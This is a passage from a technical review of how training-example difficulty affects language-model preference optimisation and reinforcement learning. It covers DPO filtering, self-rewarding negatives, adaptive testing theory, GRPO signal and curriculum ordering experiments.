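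In Zhu and colleagues' experiment on controlled text generation, toxicity fell from 6.3 per cent with standard DPO to 2.3 per cent when RAPPO dropped up to four pairs from each batch of 32. The average reward was also highest at that setting. It declined when RAPPO dropped up to eight pairs, but stayed above that of standard DPO. RAPPO discards much less data than Selective DPO, which drops about half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark that scores helpfulness and harm separately, Zhu and colleagues report a helpfulness score 35 per cent higher than DPO's and a "harmlessness" score 21 per cent lower. They present both as gains, so the second score presumably measures harm.

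These are among the few safety results for this position, but they do not show how the model would respond to a new kind of attack. The rule is also odd for safety training. If a model assigns a higher probability to burglary instructions than to a refusal, training has a lot to correct, yet RAPPO may drop that pair because its loss is high. The rule also compares the probabilities of whole answers, which tend to be lower for longer answers, so it may treat some pairs as suspect only because the chosen answer is longer.

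### Negatives from the initial model

A filter can discard close pairs from a fixed dataset, but in iterative training the gap between chosen and rejected answers narrows because the model improves. Wang and colleagues, who had measured the ninefold shrinkage in ordinary self-rewarding, ran the main test of keeping this gap wide across rounds. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and grade answers, and kept a copy of this initial model. In each round, they sampled seven answers to a prompt from the current model and seven from the initial one, and the current model scored all fourteen. The chosen answer was the current model's best, and the rejected answer was the worst of the fourteen, which will tend to come from the initial model as the current model improves.

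| Round | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary / initial-model negatives (%) | Arena-Hard, ordinary / initial-model negatives (%) | MT-Bench, ordinary / initial-model negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 / 14.35 | 6.7 / 8.1 | 5.33 / 5.39 |
| 2 | 17.00 / 20.96 | 7.7 / 10.2 | 5.60 / 5.76 |
| 3 | 17.54 / 24.75 | 9.4 / 11.4 | 5.74 / 5.86 |
| 4 | 19.92 / 25.73 | 8.8 / 13.4 | 5.66 / 5.88 |

In round one, the current and initial models are the same network, so the new procedure only adds candidates, and the results are close. In round two, the length-controlled win rate rose 6.6 points with the initial model's negatives and 3.7 points with ordinary ones. By round four, the gap between the two win rates was 5.8 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, but the advantage appears in every round and on all three benchmarks, and it is several times larger than the one Xu and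 colleagues found for their rising schedule.

The full method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, also improves the chosen answers. In each round, Wang and colleagues train a temporary "future" model on the pairs just described and sample seven answers from it. The best of these replaces the current model's best answer as the chosen one if the current model scores it higher. They then train the current model on the upgraded pairs. Since this doubles the training in each round, they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The length-controlled win rate reached 27.94 per cent, 2.2 points more than using the initial model's negatives achieved alone. The paper gives the first round's win rate as 20.48 in one place and 24.08 in another. Most of the improvement over ordinary self-rewarding therefore came from the change in negatives.

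Wang and colleagues describe ordinary self-rewarding as liable to collapse, but that word is too strong for what they measured. Although the model improved more slowly than with easy negatives, its length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 8.73 per cent before preference training to 19.92 per cent after the fourth. Its scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench fell slightly in the last round, by amounts that could be chance.

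They also tested the full method on four kinds of task that the training had not targeted. Only HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is new here.

| Test | Before preference training (%) | Ordinary self-rewarding, four rounds (%) | Temporal Self-Rewarding, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| GSM8K | 53.0 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.5 | 51.8 | 54.4 |
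| HumanEval | 22.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 |

Ordinary self-rewarding made almost no progress on these tests after its second round, which is consistent with a fading signal. Temporal Self-Rewarding scored higher on all four, but not by much. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a difference of 2.4 points is four problems, and the difference on GSM8K is about 17 questions out of 1,319. The gain on TruthfulQA is the most substantial. These figures are for the full method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the easy negatives and how much from improving the chosen answers. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

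### Why a closing gap might slow learning

Wang and colleagues base their talk of collapse on their bound on the direction factor in the DPO gradient. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and $g(h)$ for the gradient of the log-probability of the answer with representation $h$. The direction of the update is then $g(h_w) - g(h_l)$. If $g$ varies smoothly, there is a maximum rate $C$ at which it can change along the straight line from one representation to the other, and so

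$$\lVert g(h_w) - g(h_l) \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert.$$

The weight $1-\sigma(d)$ is never more than 1, so it cannot compensate when the representations of the two answers converge. Wang and colleagues found that these representations became more similar over the rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

The argument has several weak points. The proof takes derivatives with respect to the text as if it were continuous, but text is made of discrete tokens. Small gradients also don't necessarily slow learning. Most developers train language models with some version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so if all the gradients shrink together, the steps can stay about the same size. The greater danger is probably that noise makes up more of each step.

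Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the remedy works also gets the effect of the implicit reward difference $d$ backwards. The weight in the gradient falls as $d$ rises, yet they write that a wide quality gap keeps the gradient strong by keeping $d$ large and positive. Easy negatives may make its direction clearer, but a large $d$ would weaken the update.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a sounder account of the lost signal, along with an objection to relying on easy negatives. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen answers come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

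$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

When chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best model is the reference model. When the distributions differ, Pan and colleagues argue that the rejected answers matter much less than the chosen ones. Two very different sets of rejected answers can still produce similar models if they differ only in answers that seldom appear among the chosen ones.

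Their experiments support this. Performance hardly changed when they varied the quality of the rejected answers and held the chosen ones fixed. It rose consistently when they improved the chosen answers and held the rejected ones fixed, and it also rose when they improved both and kept the gap in quality between them constant. They conclude that methods for widening the gap work mainly because these methods tend to produce better chosen answers.

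They also analyse a simplified case in which the chosen answers stay fixed while the model keeps writing new negatives, and show that it amounts to supervised training on the chosen answers. SPIN works roughly this way. When Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline, the length-controlled win rate started at 8.73 per cent, dropped as low as 4.97, and was only 8.93 after four rounds.

The objection does not fully refute the result for initial-model negatives. The two versions of the model were almost equally good before the second round, so their chosen answers were probably similar in quality. Yet the version with easier negatives gained nearly twice as much in that round. Both findings can be true if self-rewarding pairs are already so similar by the second round that they approach the formula's extreme case. After that round, the comparison is harder to interpret because the stronger model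 also writes better chosen answers.

The formula also suggests a danger in using old negatives. The initial model's answers differ from the current model's in every respect that training has changed, whether or not the change was an improvement. If answers have grown longer since round one, the negatives will tend to be short, and training on them will push the model to write even longer answers.

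One experiment by Wang and colleagues looks like a case of this. They replaced the model's own judgments with those of a separate judge model, AutoJ-13B. In the second round of Temporal Self-Rewarding, the raw win rate rose from 31.3 to 35.4 per cent, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6 to 19.9. The latter was about the same as the 19.6 per cent that ordinary self-rewarding reached with the same judge, although Temporal Self-Rewarding remained well ahead on Arena-Hard (22.4 against 13.8). A developer who reuses old negatives would be wise to match their length to that of the chosen answers.

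### Larger models and later rounds

Defenders of harder negatives can reply that a pair too hard for one model may suit a stronger one, and some of the best evidence for this comes from researchers who favour easier pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a dataset sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a curve to ten runs at each size and found that performance peaked with the easiest 64 per cent of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71 per cent for 7 billion and 81 per cent for 14 billion. The best cut-off also depends on the particular model. Ordering the 7-billion model's data by what the 3-billion model found difficult helped, but less than ordering it by the larger model's own losses.

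Model size also affects the results of Wang and colleagues, though the pattern is less clear. Temporal Self-Rewarding beat ordinary self-rewarding by 8.0 points of length-controlled win rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama but by only 3.1 on the 70-billion-parameter version, where the raw win rates were almost the same (33.7 against 32.9 per cent). On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, neither method raised the length-controlled rate by as much as half a point. Qwen-2.5-7B gained the most, at 12.5 points. Perhaps very small models cannot learn even from easy pairs and very large ones do not need them, but five models from three families are too few to establish this.

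A model can become more tolerant of difficult prompts without gaining parameters. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, another version of their study of prompt difficulty, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed the hardest 30 per cent of prompts from the training data of Tulu-3-8B. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 34.4 to 36.9 per cent, whereas removing a random 30 per cent lowered it to 33.5. They also tried to improve the chosen answers to hard prompts by taking them from a 70-billion-parameter model. This made no difference for the hardest fifth of prompts, and for the hardest two fifths it cut the win rate to 26.1 per cent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the model's own capacity, although answers from another model may also be harder to imitate. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters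 as Tulu-3-8B and started from the same pretrained model but was trained differently afterwards, did almost as well on hard prompts as on easy ones.

If later training can raise a model's tolerance, repeated rounds of preference training might too. A filter that suits the model in round one would then discard useful pairs by round four. Negatives from the initial model would also become outdated, because they would correct faults the model no longer has. The advantage of old negatives did narrow, from 7.2 points in the third round to 5.8 in the fourth, but this may be noise because each method was run only once.

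The pairs also become harder over the rounds, so the outcome depends on whether the model's ability grows faster than their difficulty. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues it apparently did not, at least through round three, since the benefit of easy negatives kept increasing. A few rounds of preference training also may not improve a model as much as a fourfold increase in size. A larger model usually knows more, whereas a model that trains on its own answers gets few new facts from them and mostly learns which of its existing answers to favour. Gao and colleagues compared different models, not one model after successive rounds, so a developer cannot use their percentages to decide how quickly to relax the filter and would have to measure difficulty again as the model changes.

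## The case for matching difficulty to the model's current ability

A developer who remeasures difficulty every round can use the results to choose the next prompts as well as to discard unsuitable ones. Under this approach, training always uses prompts at the edge of the model's ability, usually those it gets right about half the time. The prompts then become harder as fast as the model improves, and the developer doesn't have to set the difficulty of each round in advance.

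The theory of testing and the mathematics of reinforcement learning both seem to support matching difficulty to the model's current ability, through the same formula. A test question reveals most about a person's ability when the person is equally likely to get it right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts earn the same score, which happens least often when it succeeds half the time. But training, unlike testing, is meant to change ability.

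### How an adaptive test chooses its questions

An ordinary exam gives everyone the same questions, so strong candidates spend much of it on questions that are too easy for them, and weak candidates on questions that are too hard. In a computerised adaptive test, software chooses each question, or item, based on the candidate's earlier answers. The GRE and the GMAT, both admission tests for postgraduate study, have used this method.

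The software needs a model of how ability and difficulty together produce answers, and item response theory supplies one. Its simplest version, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, places people and items on a single scale. A person of ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to a person and an item instead of two answers. The person succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty, and about 95 per cent of the time when ability is three units higher.

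Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down $\theta$. It is the square of the rate at which $p$ changes with ability, divided by the variance of the answer when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the Rasch model the rate and the variance both equal $p(1-p)$, so

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

One item's information is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.1275 at 85 per cent and 0.0475 at 95 per cent. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information across items. To reduce that error to 0.3, a test needs 45 items at 50 per cent success, 88 at 85 per cent and 234 at 95 per cent. A test that is much too easy must therefore be about five times as long as one the candidate gets half right.

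Nobody knows a candidate's ability at the start, so the software has to approach the right difficulty in steps. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, describe the procedure for the Rasch model. If the candidate gets the first item right, the items become harder until the first mistake. Otherwise, they become easier until the first success. After that, the software finds the ability that makes the answers so far most probable and sets the next item at that difficulty. Chang and Ying prove that the estimate converges on the true ability, and that after $n$ items its variance is about $4/n$, as low as if every item had matched the candidate's ability exactly. The test stops when the standard error falls below a threshold or the candidate reaches a maximum number of items.

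Matching difficulty to ability can greatly reduce the number of items a test needs. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer trials to measure people's ability with a Bayesian form of adaptive testing. They prefer it partly because the usual rule treats the current estimate of ability as exact, although the estimate is poor early in a test. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive procedure ranked unfamiliar language models on tasks such as summarising and translation with 2 per cent of the items. Its rankings correlated at 0.75 with those from the full set, 0.13 higher than random sampling achieved.

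That 2 per cent excludes calibration, the work of measuring each item's difficulty before the test can use it. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their items on the scores of 17 other models at four settings each, and estimate that the savings make up for this work after about 70 evaluations. In *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade*, Hirose (2025) reports that calibrating an online system of university mathematics exercises in Japan took 17 months and 7,383 answers to randomly chosen questions.

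Hirose's data also show that a short test can miss its target by a wide margin. Students answered only five or seven questions at a sitting, and over ten years they got 35.3 per cent of 138,143 questions right instead of the expected half. The system chooses the first question with no information about the student, and a short test leaves few questions to correct a bad start. Other causes probably contributed, since abandoned questions were counted as attempts, and some topics contain many questions so hard that students may have guessed.

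Operational tests also limit how often any one item appears, because candidates might otherwise pass it on. The risk is greatest for highly discriminating items, which separate people just above a certain ability from people just below it. These items are very informative near that ability and almost useless elsewhere, so Chang and Ying recommend saving them for late in the test, when the ability estimate is good enough to use them well.

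### Why learning might be fastest at 85 per cent

Information about a learner is useful to a teacher, but the teacher's aim is to help the learner improve. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) found in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* that one class of learners improves fastest at a success rate of about 85 per cent.

Their learner makes two-way choices, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let $\Delta$ be the strength of the evidence for the correct choice, so that a small $\Delta$ means a hard case. The learner perceives this strength with random noise added, and chooses wrongly when the noise outweighs it. Let $k$ be the learner's precision, which is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the error rate is

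$$E = \Phi(-k\Delta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The learner improves by gradient descent on its error rate, and the speed at which precision grows depends on how much a small gain in precision would reduce errors:

$$-\frac{\partial E}{\partial k} = \Delta\,\varphi(k\Delta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. On a very easy case $\varphi(k\Delta)$ is close to zero, because the learner hardly ever makes a mistake that more precision would prevent. On a very hard case $\Delta$ itself is close to zero, and more precision doesn't help much because there is so little evidence to perceive. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $k\Delta = 1$, and so an error rate of $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.87 per cent. As the learner becomes more precise, the best cases become harder, but the best error rate stays the same.

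The optimal error rate depends on the shape of the noise. It rises to 18.4 per cent for Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, and to 25 per cent for Cauchy noise, which produces them more often still. Learning also slows only gradually away from the optimum. By the formula for bell-curve noise, it runs at 70 per cent of top speed when the error rate is 5 per cent, and at 75 per cent of top speed when the error rate is 30 per cent.

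Not adapting difficulty at all hurts learning more than missing the exact target error rate. Precision grows as the square root of time $t$ when training holds the error rate constant, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log t}$ when it holds the difficulty constant, because the cases soon become too easy. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule on simulated learners, including a small neural network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The network's accuracy on new digits was highest after training at an error rate of about 15 per cent, and differed by around 10 percentage points between the best and worst error rates tried.

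The rule does not apply to every learner. Its derivation assumes that the learner trains on one example at a time and chooses between two options, and Wilson and colleagues leave batches and longer lists of options for later work. They also point out that an ideal Bayesian learner with perfect memory would reach the same conclusions from a given set of examples in any order.

The 85 per cent figure assumes a choice between two options, which explains much of its apparent conflict with the 50 per cent figure. A learner who guesses between two options is right half the time, so a 50 per cent success rate means that the learner cannot tell them apart. Guessing almost never solves an open-ended maths problem, so a model that solves one in half its attempts already has most of the necessary skill. Neither figure therefore applies to the other kind of task.

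### When every attempt earns the same score

In reinforcement learning, GRPO samples a group of attempts at one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. This is the same expression as the information in a Rasch item. When all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group produces no update.

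A group of $G$ attempts gives no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. For a group of 8, that is under 1 per cent at a success rate of 0.5, 27 per cent at 0.85 and 66 per cent at 0.95. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems and found that 44 per cent of groups of 8 would give no signal. The useful range of success rates is still wide. According to *DRIFT* (2026), a method that sorts problems by difficulty, at least 83.2 per cent of groups of 8 contain both successes and failures at any success rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

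How much a mixed group contributes depends on the algorithm. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for one prompt is the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. In large groups this makes the update proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has updates proportional to $p(1-p)$, which matches the testing formula. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt with a 95 per cent success rate has 19 per cent of the weight of one at 50 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under GRPO. *ThinkPrior* (2026) instead measures the sum of the squared adjusted rewards. Under GRPO this sum is the same for every mixed group, so by this measure difficulty affects only how often mixed groups occur. All these measures peak at a 50 per cent success rate, but they differ in how much a developer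 loses by moving away from it.

The factor of five from adaptive testing also appears here. The group size needed to deliver a given share of a very large group's update is roughly proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. A prompt that the model solves 5 per cent of the time therefore needs about 5.3 times as many attempts as one it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick's exact calculation for a 95 per cent share gives a slightly larger ratio, 69 attempts to 11.

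Safety training also produces groups of responses that all earn the same reward, which give GRPO no learning signal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts. Under the safety instructions used in training, the model could give eight good refusals to a harmful request or eight equally helpful answers to a harmless one, and GRPO would learn from neither group. Training repeated each prompt about 80 times, so the few prompts whose responses still differed in reward came to dominate the updates. GRPO did learn from a set of 1,000 prompts, which fits this explanation, though the greater variety of the larger set could also have helped.

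### Two methods that aim for the middle

AdaRFT, which Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, works much like an adaptive test. Before training, a separate model attempts every maths problem 128 times, and each problem gets a difficulty from 0 to 100 according to the share of attempts that fail. Training starts with a target difficulty $T$ of 0. At each step the model attempts the 1,024 problems closest to the target, and the average reward $R$ then moves the target:

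$$T_{\text{new}} = T + 50\tanh\bigl(2(R-0.5)\bigr),$$

within the limits of the scale. If the model solves 60 per cent of a batch, the target rises by about 10 points, and if it solves 40 per cent, the target falls by the same amount. The difficulties themselves never change, so the method assumes that problems which are hard for one model are also hard for another.

Shi and colleagues compared target success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.5 gave the highest accuracy throughout training. This is evidence for a middle target, but three widely spaced values can't show whether 0.5 is better than, say, 0.65. Their main experiments used PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare attempts within a group, so silent groups can't fully explain any benefit.

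Online difficulty filtering needs no advance calibration. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the current model attempts each prompt 16 times. The prompt enters the batch only if the share of correct attempts lies within set limits, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and sampling continues until the batch has 16 prompts. The measurement is always up to date, but the attempts at rejected prompts are wasted. Narrow limits waste many attempts because 16 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, a prompt whose true success rate is exactly one half would fail the check 45 per cent of the time.

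A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 30.1 per cent on five maths tests with filter limits of 0.3 and 0.7, and 26.3 per cent without a filter. One control gives reason for caution about differences of this size. Removing only the prompts that the model always solved lowered the average to 24.2 per cent, although by the argument above such prompts contribute almost nothing, and replacing them should have helped. Either the balance of easy and hard prompts in a batch matters in a way the theory leaves out, or a difference of two points can arise by chance.

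Bae and colleagues also tested other versions of the model on the batches that the filter had selected. The model in training had solved about half of each batch throughout, but the later batches were increasingly hard for its original version. Matching had therefore produced a progression from easy to hard without a preset schedule.

Developers can also adjust problems instead of selecting them. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) introduces a method that gives the model the opening of a solution and varies its length to hold the success rate near a target. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) borrows more directly from testing, using an item response model to predict the success rate and help steer it towards 50 per cent.

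The theorem most often given for the 50 per cent target is weaker than it looks. Bae and colleagues consider the best model attainable under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the initial one, and calculate how far apart the two are on a given prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, the distance is

$$D = \log\bigl(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\bigr) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

They state that $D$ is never less than $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is greatest when $p$ is one half, and Shi and colleagues rely on the same bound. But the expression is an approximation for large $\beta$, not a true lower bound. With $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, $D$ is 0.035, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.045. For small $\beta$, $D$ peaks far from one half, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the peak is at a success rate of about 10 per cent. In any case, $D$ measures how far the model could eventually move on a prompt, not how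 much it learns from the next step. Shi and colleagues themselves say that the bound offers an intuition and does not prove that progress is fastest at one half. The arithmetic of silent groups is a stronger reason to avoid very easy and very hard prompts.

### Measuring an ability and changing it

An adaptive test can combine information from all its items because the candidate's ability stays the same. In training, each update changes the model, so earlier results gradually go out of date. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens during GRPO training on maths problems. Success rates lost most of their relation to earlier values within about 100 steps, while the difficulty ranking of problems that need the same skill lasted for several hundred. With 100,000 prompts and batches of 256, the model meets a given prompt only once every several hundred steps.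 By then the prompt's recorded success rate is out of date, but its place in the ranking may still be right.

FADE therefore estimates each prompt's difficulty, which changes slowly, separately from the model's abilities, which change quickly. The results on each batch update the predictions for every prompt that draws on the same abilities. This partly supports AdaRFT's approach of keeping a fixed ranking and moving only the target. Stopping at intervals to test the model again takes less compute. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (Pant, Tonmoy and Fu, 2026) did this every 100 steps, with 100 arithmetic puzzles at each of four levels. It moved to harder puzzles sooner if the model was ahead of schedule, and brought back more easy ones if the model had begun to forget them. In one run this took about 13 hours, compared with 11.5 for a fixed schedule.

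Even an up-to-date measurement does not settle which item teaches best. A teaching policy can reasonably be designed to maximise something other than information. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), for example, aims to set each student the hardest exercise that the student can still solve. The reward is zero if the student fails and $d$ if the student succeeds, where $d$ is the exercise's distance in difficulty above the easiest one available. Under the Rasch model, the expected reward is greatest when the probability of success is $p = 1 - 1/d$, which is 50 per cent for an exercise two units above the easiest and 75 per cent for one four units above it. This reward is only a proxy for learning, but it shows that accepting the Rasch model does not by itself give an educator a reason to aim for a success rate of one half.

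Measuring ability on a single scale is a further problem. Duncun and colleagues used 32 dimensions for mathematics alone. They derived these from the wording of the problems, so 32 is a modelling choice rather than a count of real skills, but one dimension was evidently too few for their purposes. A single scale is likely to fit alignment even less well, because some of alignment's goals conflict. On a Rasch scale, a more able test-taker does better on every item, but a model that becomes readier to refuse does better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a playwright's request for a burglary scene.

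Standard testing practice could conceal this conflict. Balkır and colleagues exclude any item on which weaker models tend to outscore stronger ones, since it only confuses a ranking on one scale. In a safety test made up mostly of harmful requests, the harmless requests could look faulty for this reason, and excluding them would remove the only check on over-refusal. A developer would need at least two scales and would have to match difficulty on each.

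### From prompts to preference pairs

Nearly all of this is about the success rate on a prompt, whereas the dispute over negatives is about the quality gap within a pair. With right-or-wrong scoring, the success rate determines how many pairs a prompt can supply but doesn't change the gap. If $c$ of $G$ attempts are correct, there are $c(G-c)$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Eight attempts yield 16 pairs when they split evenly, 7 when only one is correct, and none when all are correct or all are wrong. This is why Pang and colleagues ran short of pairs as their model improved.

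DPO also lacks the weighting that makes GRPO's update depend on $p$, since every pair starts a round with the same weight. If the developer takes one pair from each prompt, the variance argument shows which prompts can supply a pair, but it is not a reason to prefer those with $p$ near 1/2.

When a judge gives graded scores, the variance argument favours a wide quality gap. Bae and colleagues show that if scores are normally distributed, the distance $D$ equals the variance of the scores divided by $2\beta^2$. Prompts with the greatest variance also have the widest expected gap between best and worst answers, and Ye and colleagues got their best results by choosing such prompts. A developer can therefore match prompts to the model's ability while keeping negatives easy.

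The 85 per cent rule is more relevant to preference pairs, since choosing the better of two answers is a two-way choice. It might suggest using pairs that the model ranks correctly about 85 per cent of the time, which would exclude the charger pair in round three and pairs on which the model can only guess. But the derivation assumes gradient descent on the error rate, while DPO minimises a logistic loss in which wrongly ranked pairs keep a large weight. The rule is therefore a hypothesis to test for DPO, and its broad peak suggests that the exact percentage would matter little.

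The case is much stronger for dropping prompts on which every answer earns the same score, and for rechecking prompts as the model changes. Safety training needs a different cut-off, however. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in ten. A filter that makes 16 attempts and keeps prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 would discard this one 93 per cent of the time. That is reasonable for a maths problem the model has nearly mastered, but safety training should eliminate harmful answers that occur one time in ten. At a rate of one in a hundred, a developer would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The search would be worthwhile, because that failure and a refusal make a clear preference pair.

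## The case that the order of training matters little

The proposals to raise difficulty, keep it low or match it to the model's ability all assume that a model's final behaviour depends on when it is trained on each example. Other researchers doubt this. They agree that the choice of examples matters, but expect a random order to work about as well as a planned one for the same amount of computation. If they are right, a developer can drop the useless examples and shuffle the rest.

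In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the example of a student with two textbooks to explain why order might matter little. The student can reread both books until their knowledge stops changing, the books never contradict each other, and learning from one never makes the student forget the other. The student ends up knowing the same things whether they finish one book first or alternate chapters. For a simple linear model that meets similar conditions, they prove that order has almost no effect.

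The effect of order is hard to tell from chance, though order could still matter because real training stops early, uses conflicting data and causes forgetting. In 761 supervised training runs on competition mathematics, the largest difference Chen and colleagues found between two orders was 6.2 percentage points. When they repeated that comparison twice, they got differences of 1.0 and −1.5 points. A developer who tries many orders will always find one that scores best, even if all of them are equally good. Doubling the data, by contrast, reliably added 4.6 points.

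Few experiments isolate order completely. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), which argues that fixed orderings matter, distinguishes reordering the same examples from using a curriculum, which usually also changes which examples the model sees. This distinction is harder to draw in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts. A problem that produces only failures early in training may later produce a useful mixture of right and wrong answers, so moving it changes what the model can learn from it.

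### Problems harder than any in training

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of task that ought to favour a curriculum, because each hard problem contains easier ones. The first is chains of comparisons such as "Joshua has 29 metres of rope, 5 more than Alex", where each new person adds a step. The second is adding up a list of quantities. The third is knights and knaves, a logic puzzle in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. Adding people makes the puzzle harder.

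The experiments compared uniform sampling from all the training levels with four schedules. Two schedules took the levels one at a time, either from easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest. The other two started with only the easiest or only the hardest level and gradually added the rest. Every schedule had the same number of gradient updates. The six models had between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters. The tests included problems harder than any in training, where, for example, chains had at most five steps and lists at most ten quantities.

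| Accuracy after GRPO (%) | Before training | Uniform sampling | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps, Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Chains of 11–18 steps, Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Chains of 11–18 steps, Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Lists of 16–19 quantities, Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Lists of 16–19 quantities, Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Lists of 16–19 quantities, Qwen3-0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

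Training changed most of these scores substantially, but the choice of schedule had almost no effect. The gaps of one or two points are within the sampling error of the tests. The other schedules gave similar results, as did PPO and supervised training, although supervised training sometimes made a model worse at the harder problems. The schedules also hardly affected the length of the models' answers, which Mordig and colleagues take as a sign that order does not change how deeply a model reasons.

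The schedules differed in their mix of difficulties as well as their order, because each one repeated its last phase. On the chains, the rising schedule spent a third of its training on the hardest level, and uniform sampling spent a fifth. So a moderate change in the mix also made little difference. But the error bars come from resampling the test problems, not from repeated training runs. Mordig and colleagues also measured only final accuracy, so a curriculum might still reach it sooner. They did not test schedules that respond to the model's progress.

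### When training on one level helps another

Results vary more on other tasks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, trained three models on mathematics and found that whether easy-first or hard-first training worked better depended on the model's capability and the task's complexity.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose a reason for this variation. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct solutions to Sudoku puzzles, which are harder with more blank cells; iGSM arithmetic problems, which vary in the number of steps; and KodCode programming tasks, which they ranked by how often a GPT model solves them. One schedule went from easy to hard, one was random, and a mixed schedule went from easy to hard but replaced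 half of each stage with random examples. The last column of the table shows an adaptive method they built on their explanation.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| iGSM | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| KodCode | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.9 |

A different fixed schedule scores highest on each task, but this could be partly chance. The iGSM and KodCode tests have only 200 problems each, so each score has a sampling error of about 3.4 points. Sudoku, with 1,000 test puzzles, is the only task where the gap between the best and worst fixed schedules clearly exceeds the sampling error.

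The explanation concerns how a training step on one level affects the others. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on problems of level $i$. A small step on level $j$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on level $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$, whereas a step on level $i$ itself would change it by about $-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_i$. Ding and Ye call the ratio of the two the relative transfer from $j$ to $i$:

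$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}.$$

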